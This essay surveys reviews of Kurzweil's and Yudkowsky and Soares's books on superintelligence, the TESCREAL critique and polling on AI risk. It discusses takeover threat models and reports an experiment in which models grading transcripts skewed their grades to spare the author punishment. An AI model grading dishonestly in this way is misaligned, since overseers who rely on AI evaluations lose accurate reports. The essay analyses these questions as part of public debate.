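In The American Scholar, Kean called Kurzweil's account of progress against poverty and disease "stirring" but didn't believe AI would speed everything up. "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes," he wrote, since crops take time to grow no matter how quickly farmers exchange information. He thought Kurzweil's insistence that the singularity is near spoiled an otherwise sharp book.

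Rich (2024), in the New York Times review that *New Book* reproduces, was harsher. Kurzweil promises a better world if people can meet the challenges, and Rich noted how much depends on that "if". Kurzweil generally expects society to adapt to risks as a technology spreads, and Rich replied that optimism pushed this far "becomes fatalism". He also disliked Kurzweil's ideas about art. Kurzweil suggests that readers could score a poem's beauty from 0 to 100, and that artists could send a character's raw thoughts straight into people's brains. Rich answered that artists do the opposite, turning raw thoughts into something clear and specific.

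Kurzweil does recommend alignment research and better institutions, so "fatalism" is not quite fair, but he gives these far less attention than the benefits. Publishers Weekly had already complained in March 2024 that he treated the possible harms "largely in passing" and offered little evidence for many of his predictions except his confidence in scientific progress. The complaint about evidence is reasonable for medical nanorobots but not for computing, where he has decades of data.

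People in the technology industry were much warmer. In endorsements printed in Kurzweil's book, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI calls it essential reading, and Peter Diamandis calls Kurzweil "the greatest oracle of our digital age". Publishers collect endorsements to sell books, and Diamandis founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, so these endorsements are weak evidence of what independent experts thought.

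### The reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares

The Argument called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "the scariest book of the year" and said the only question that mattered was whether its central claim was correct. Transformer's *Book Review* agreed with the book that companies must at some point stop building more powerful AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. It also praised the book's image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

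Transformer wanted a better book for the same cause. It found the writing smug and the sentences tortuous, and thought Yudkowsky and Soares spent too long on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl (five pages) when they used so little of the recent evidence about AI. It also asked why a superintelligence would exterminate people, given that people keep monkeys around. A reader replied that people have endangered more than half of all primate species. This shows how much harm indifference can cause, but most of those species still exist, so it doesn't fully explain why *everyone* would die.

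Almost every critic mentioned the parables that open the chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, alien birds argue about how many stones belong in a nest, to show that another intelligent species might care about very different things. In *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator, Ball (2025) wrote that the parables have "all the verve and depth of a school play about road ...". He noticed that skeptics in these stories tend to scoff at a wiser, more worried character shortly before dying horribly. A parable can make an argument easier to follow, but it can't show that skeptics are wrong about AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares decide what happens in the story.

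Ball thought the book explained current AI models deftly but skipped the most important step, which was showing why every safeguard would fail. He was angriest about the proposed halt, which he said had a huge chance of starting a nuclear war, "saving AI the job". He also doubted that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Ball makes the plan sound more reckless than it is, because Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to try diplomacy before attacking an unmonitored data center. His doubt about China is harder to answer, since a halt would depend on rival powers trusting one another in that kind of crisis.

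Transformer was more sympathetic to the halt but thought Yudkowsky and Soares had described it in the most shocking way possible. It pointed out that the threat of military force backs all international agreements, so they didn't need to dwell on bombing data centers. It also wanted them to explain why governments should choose these measures over others.

One critic partly changed their mind. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, it added that an experiment by Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would.

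The models gave opposite grades to reach the same outcome, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting something. But in that outcome nobody got punished, which is something people often want too. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support to their claim that training produces wants than to their claim that those wants will be alien. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on AI to grade other AI honestly.

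### A split among people who already worried

People who already considered AI dangerous disagreed about whether to recommend *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Collier, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommend it to general readers, although they are much less certain of its main claim than Yudkowsky and Soares are. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar position. Its writer thinks the first two parts explain the basic danger better than anything else written for the public, but would skip the third. The writer expects many opportunities to reduce the risk before superintelligence arrives and thinks most effort should go into using them.

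Collier disagrees with people who welcome anything that draws attention to the danger. "Details matter," she writes, because slightly different stories about AI lead to very different policies. If a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than all the others, no other system can keep it in check, and stopping everyone from building it may be the only protection. If several competing AIs improve over a period of years, people will have many chances to catch one seeking power and respond. She says most AI safety researchers expect something closer to the second story, and that MIRI has become increasingly isolated from the field Yudkowsky founded.

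Collier also calls the book "a regression". Yudkowsky once doubted that neural networks had much potential and later admitted his mistake, yet his conclusions haven't changed. In their chapter on why an AI wouldn't keep people alive, Yudkowsky and Soares answer five objections, all of which people had raised by 2008. She advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead because they at least contain the whole argument. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, another post on the same forum, expresses similar disappointment. Its writer had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why so many experts fear it.

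Alexander and Mowshowitz have a good case if the aim is to get people to take the danger seriously, because that doesn't require every step of the argument to be right. But MIRI also wants governments to accept a worldwide halt that would require large sacrifices, and the steps Collier finds missing matter most for that. Somebody who supports a halt because of a weak argument may stop supporting it when an opponent points out the weakness.

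### One creed or two?

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, criticizes both sides in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He begins with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality (Farrell, 2025, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*). In the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker turns to Kurzweil and describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which promises an end to death and complete control over nature, and reduces the hard problems of politics to computer programming. He calls Yudkowsky and his followers Kurzweil's intellectual successors, who also expect a superintelligence but fear what it will do.

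Becker's strongest criticism is that Kurzweil presents the future he predicts as inevitable. Kurzweil writes that people *will* have nanotechnology and *will* fill the universe with intelligence, not that they could choose to. Becker replies that even Moore's law was "a decision" that chip executives made and then spent enormous sums to carry out. He thinks talk of inevitability is convenient for people who build dangerous technology, because nobody can blame them for something that was bound to happen.

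He adds that exponential trends end. The top speed of human travel rose from about 35 miles an hour on a horse to nearly 25,000 on Apollo 10 in 1969, and nobody went faster for at least half a century. This is a fair warning about extending any curve to 2045. Becker's own expectations for AI have held up less well. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long period of stagnation, might come soon. Two years later, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

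The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put both men into a larger group. In their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", they coined an acronym for seven overlapping movements, which Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, explains roughly as follows:

- *Transhumanism*: people should use technology to enhance themselves.
- *Extropianism* and *cosmism*: people should settle space and become, or create, many new kinds of minds.
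- *Singularitarianism*: people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- *Rationalism*: a community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
- *Effective altruism*: people should use evidence to do as much good as possible.
- *Longtermism*: effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres's paper traces the values behind the race for human-level AI to twentieth-century British and American eugenics, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute. Gebru and Torres think AI companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity while building systems that concentrate power and harm marginalized people. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), they also argue that the seven TESCREAL movements rely on eugenicists' ideas about IQ and, like Christianity, divide the future into utopia and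 apocalypse.

Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the two camps share a history. Globaia's guide to their paper lists Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the leading singularitarians, along with the Singularity Institute, Singularity University and the Singularity Summit. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) also links the two men, arguing that people interpret recent progress in AI as an approaching singularity because Kurzweil and Yudkowsky spent years spreading the idea. It describes the fear as one of AI being "cruel to us", although Yudkowsky mainly fears that AI will be indifferent to us.

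Yudkowsky also helped the AI industry, whether or not he meant to. Transformer reports that he introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, whose investment in DeepMind helped start the AI race that Yudkowsky now wants to stop. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI.

But Kurzweil and Yudkowsky now want opposite policies. Brennan makes this point about Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Both men assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would be struck by how much the two parties agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting, but couldn't work out from that which laws either party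 wanted.

The comparison also works for Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. Critics who ignore the difference make mistakes. For example, Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* calls Yudkowsky a "cheerleader" for human-level AI. He was one in 1999, but he now wants governments to prevent it, by destroying data centers if necessary. *Whose Safety?* says the threat of apocalypse drives believers to build superintelligence first. This describes some company founders well, but not Yudkowsky or Soares.

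Torres could answer that goals matter more than policies. According to DAIR, Torres has written that effective altruists and *accelerationists*, who want AI as fast as possible, have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The two books also share some of their vision, since MIRI, too, hopes for a superintelligence someday. People who object to that future on principle have reason to oppose both camps. For everyone else, it matters a great deal whether companies build a superintelligence in the next few years or wait decades.

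A creed's history also can't show whether its predictions are true. Even if eugenicists shaped modern ideas about intelligence, a machine might still outperform people at science and strategy. Brennan sees nothing sinister in atheists looking for hope and purpose in a better world, which they have done since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. The religious comparison is a good reason to check whether believers are ignoring evidence, as Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of doing, but it doesn't prove that they are.

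Gebru and Torres are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on policy than the label suggests. In the abstract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that human-level AI is too vaguely defined to test properly for safety, and they question whether anyone should build it. Brennan reports that Torres supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research and doubts that governments could enforce it without some threat of force.

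### Did the books change public opinion?

Opinion polls don't reliably show how many people accept either book's argument. People who tell pollsters they worry about AI may not agree with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2 percent could reasonably be very concerned. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want tougher regulation or a slower pace rather than a worldwide halt.

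Polls are also unlikely to show whether either book changed anyone's mind. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If a million of them had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and all become worried as a result, the share of worried adults would have risen by less than half a percentage point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. The book could have had a larger effect through interviews and news coverage, but people were also hearing warnings from the heads of AI companies, using chatbots and worrying about their jobs. To separate the book's influence from all this, researchers could give it to a random selection of people, then compare their opinions some months later with those of similar people who hadn't received it.
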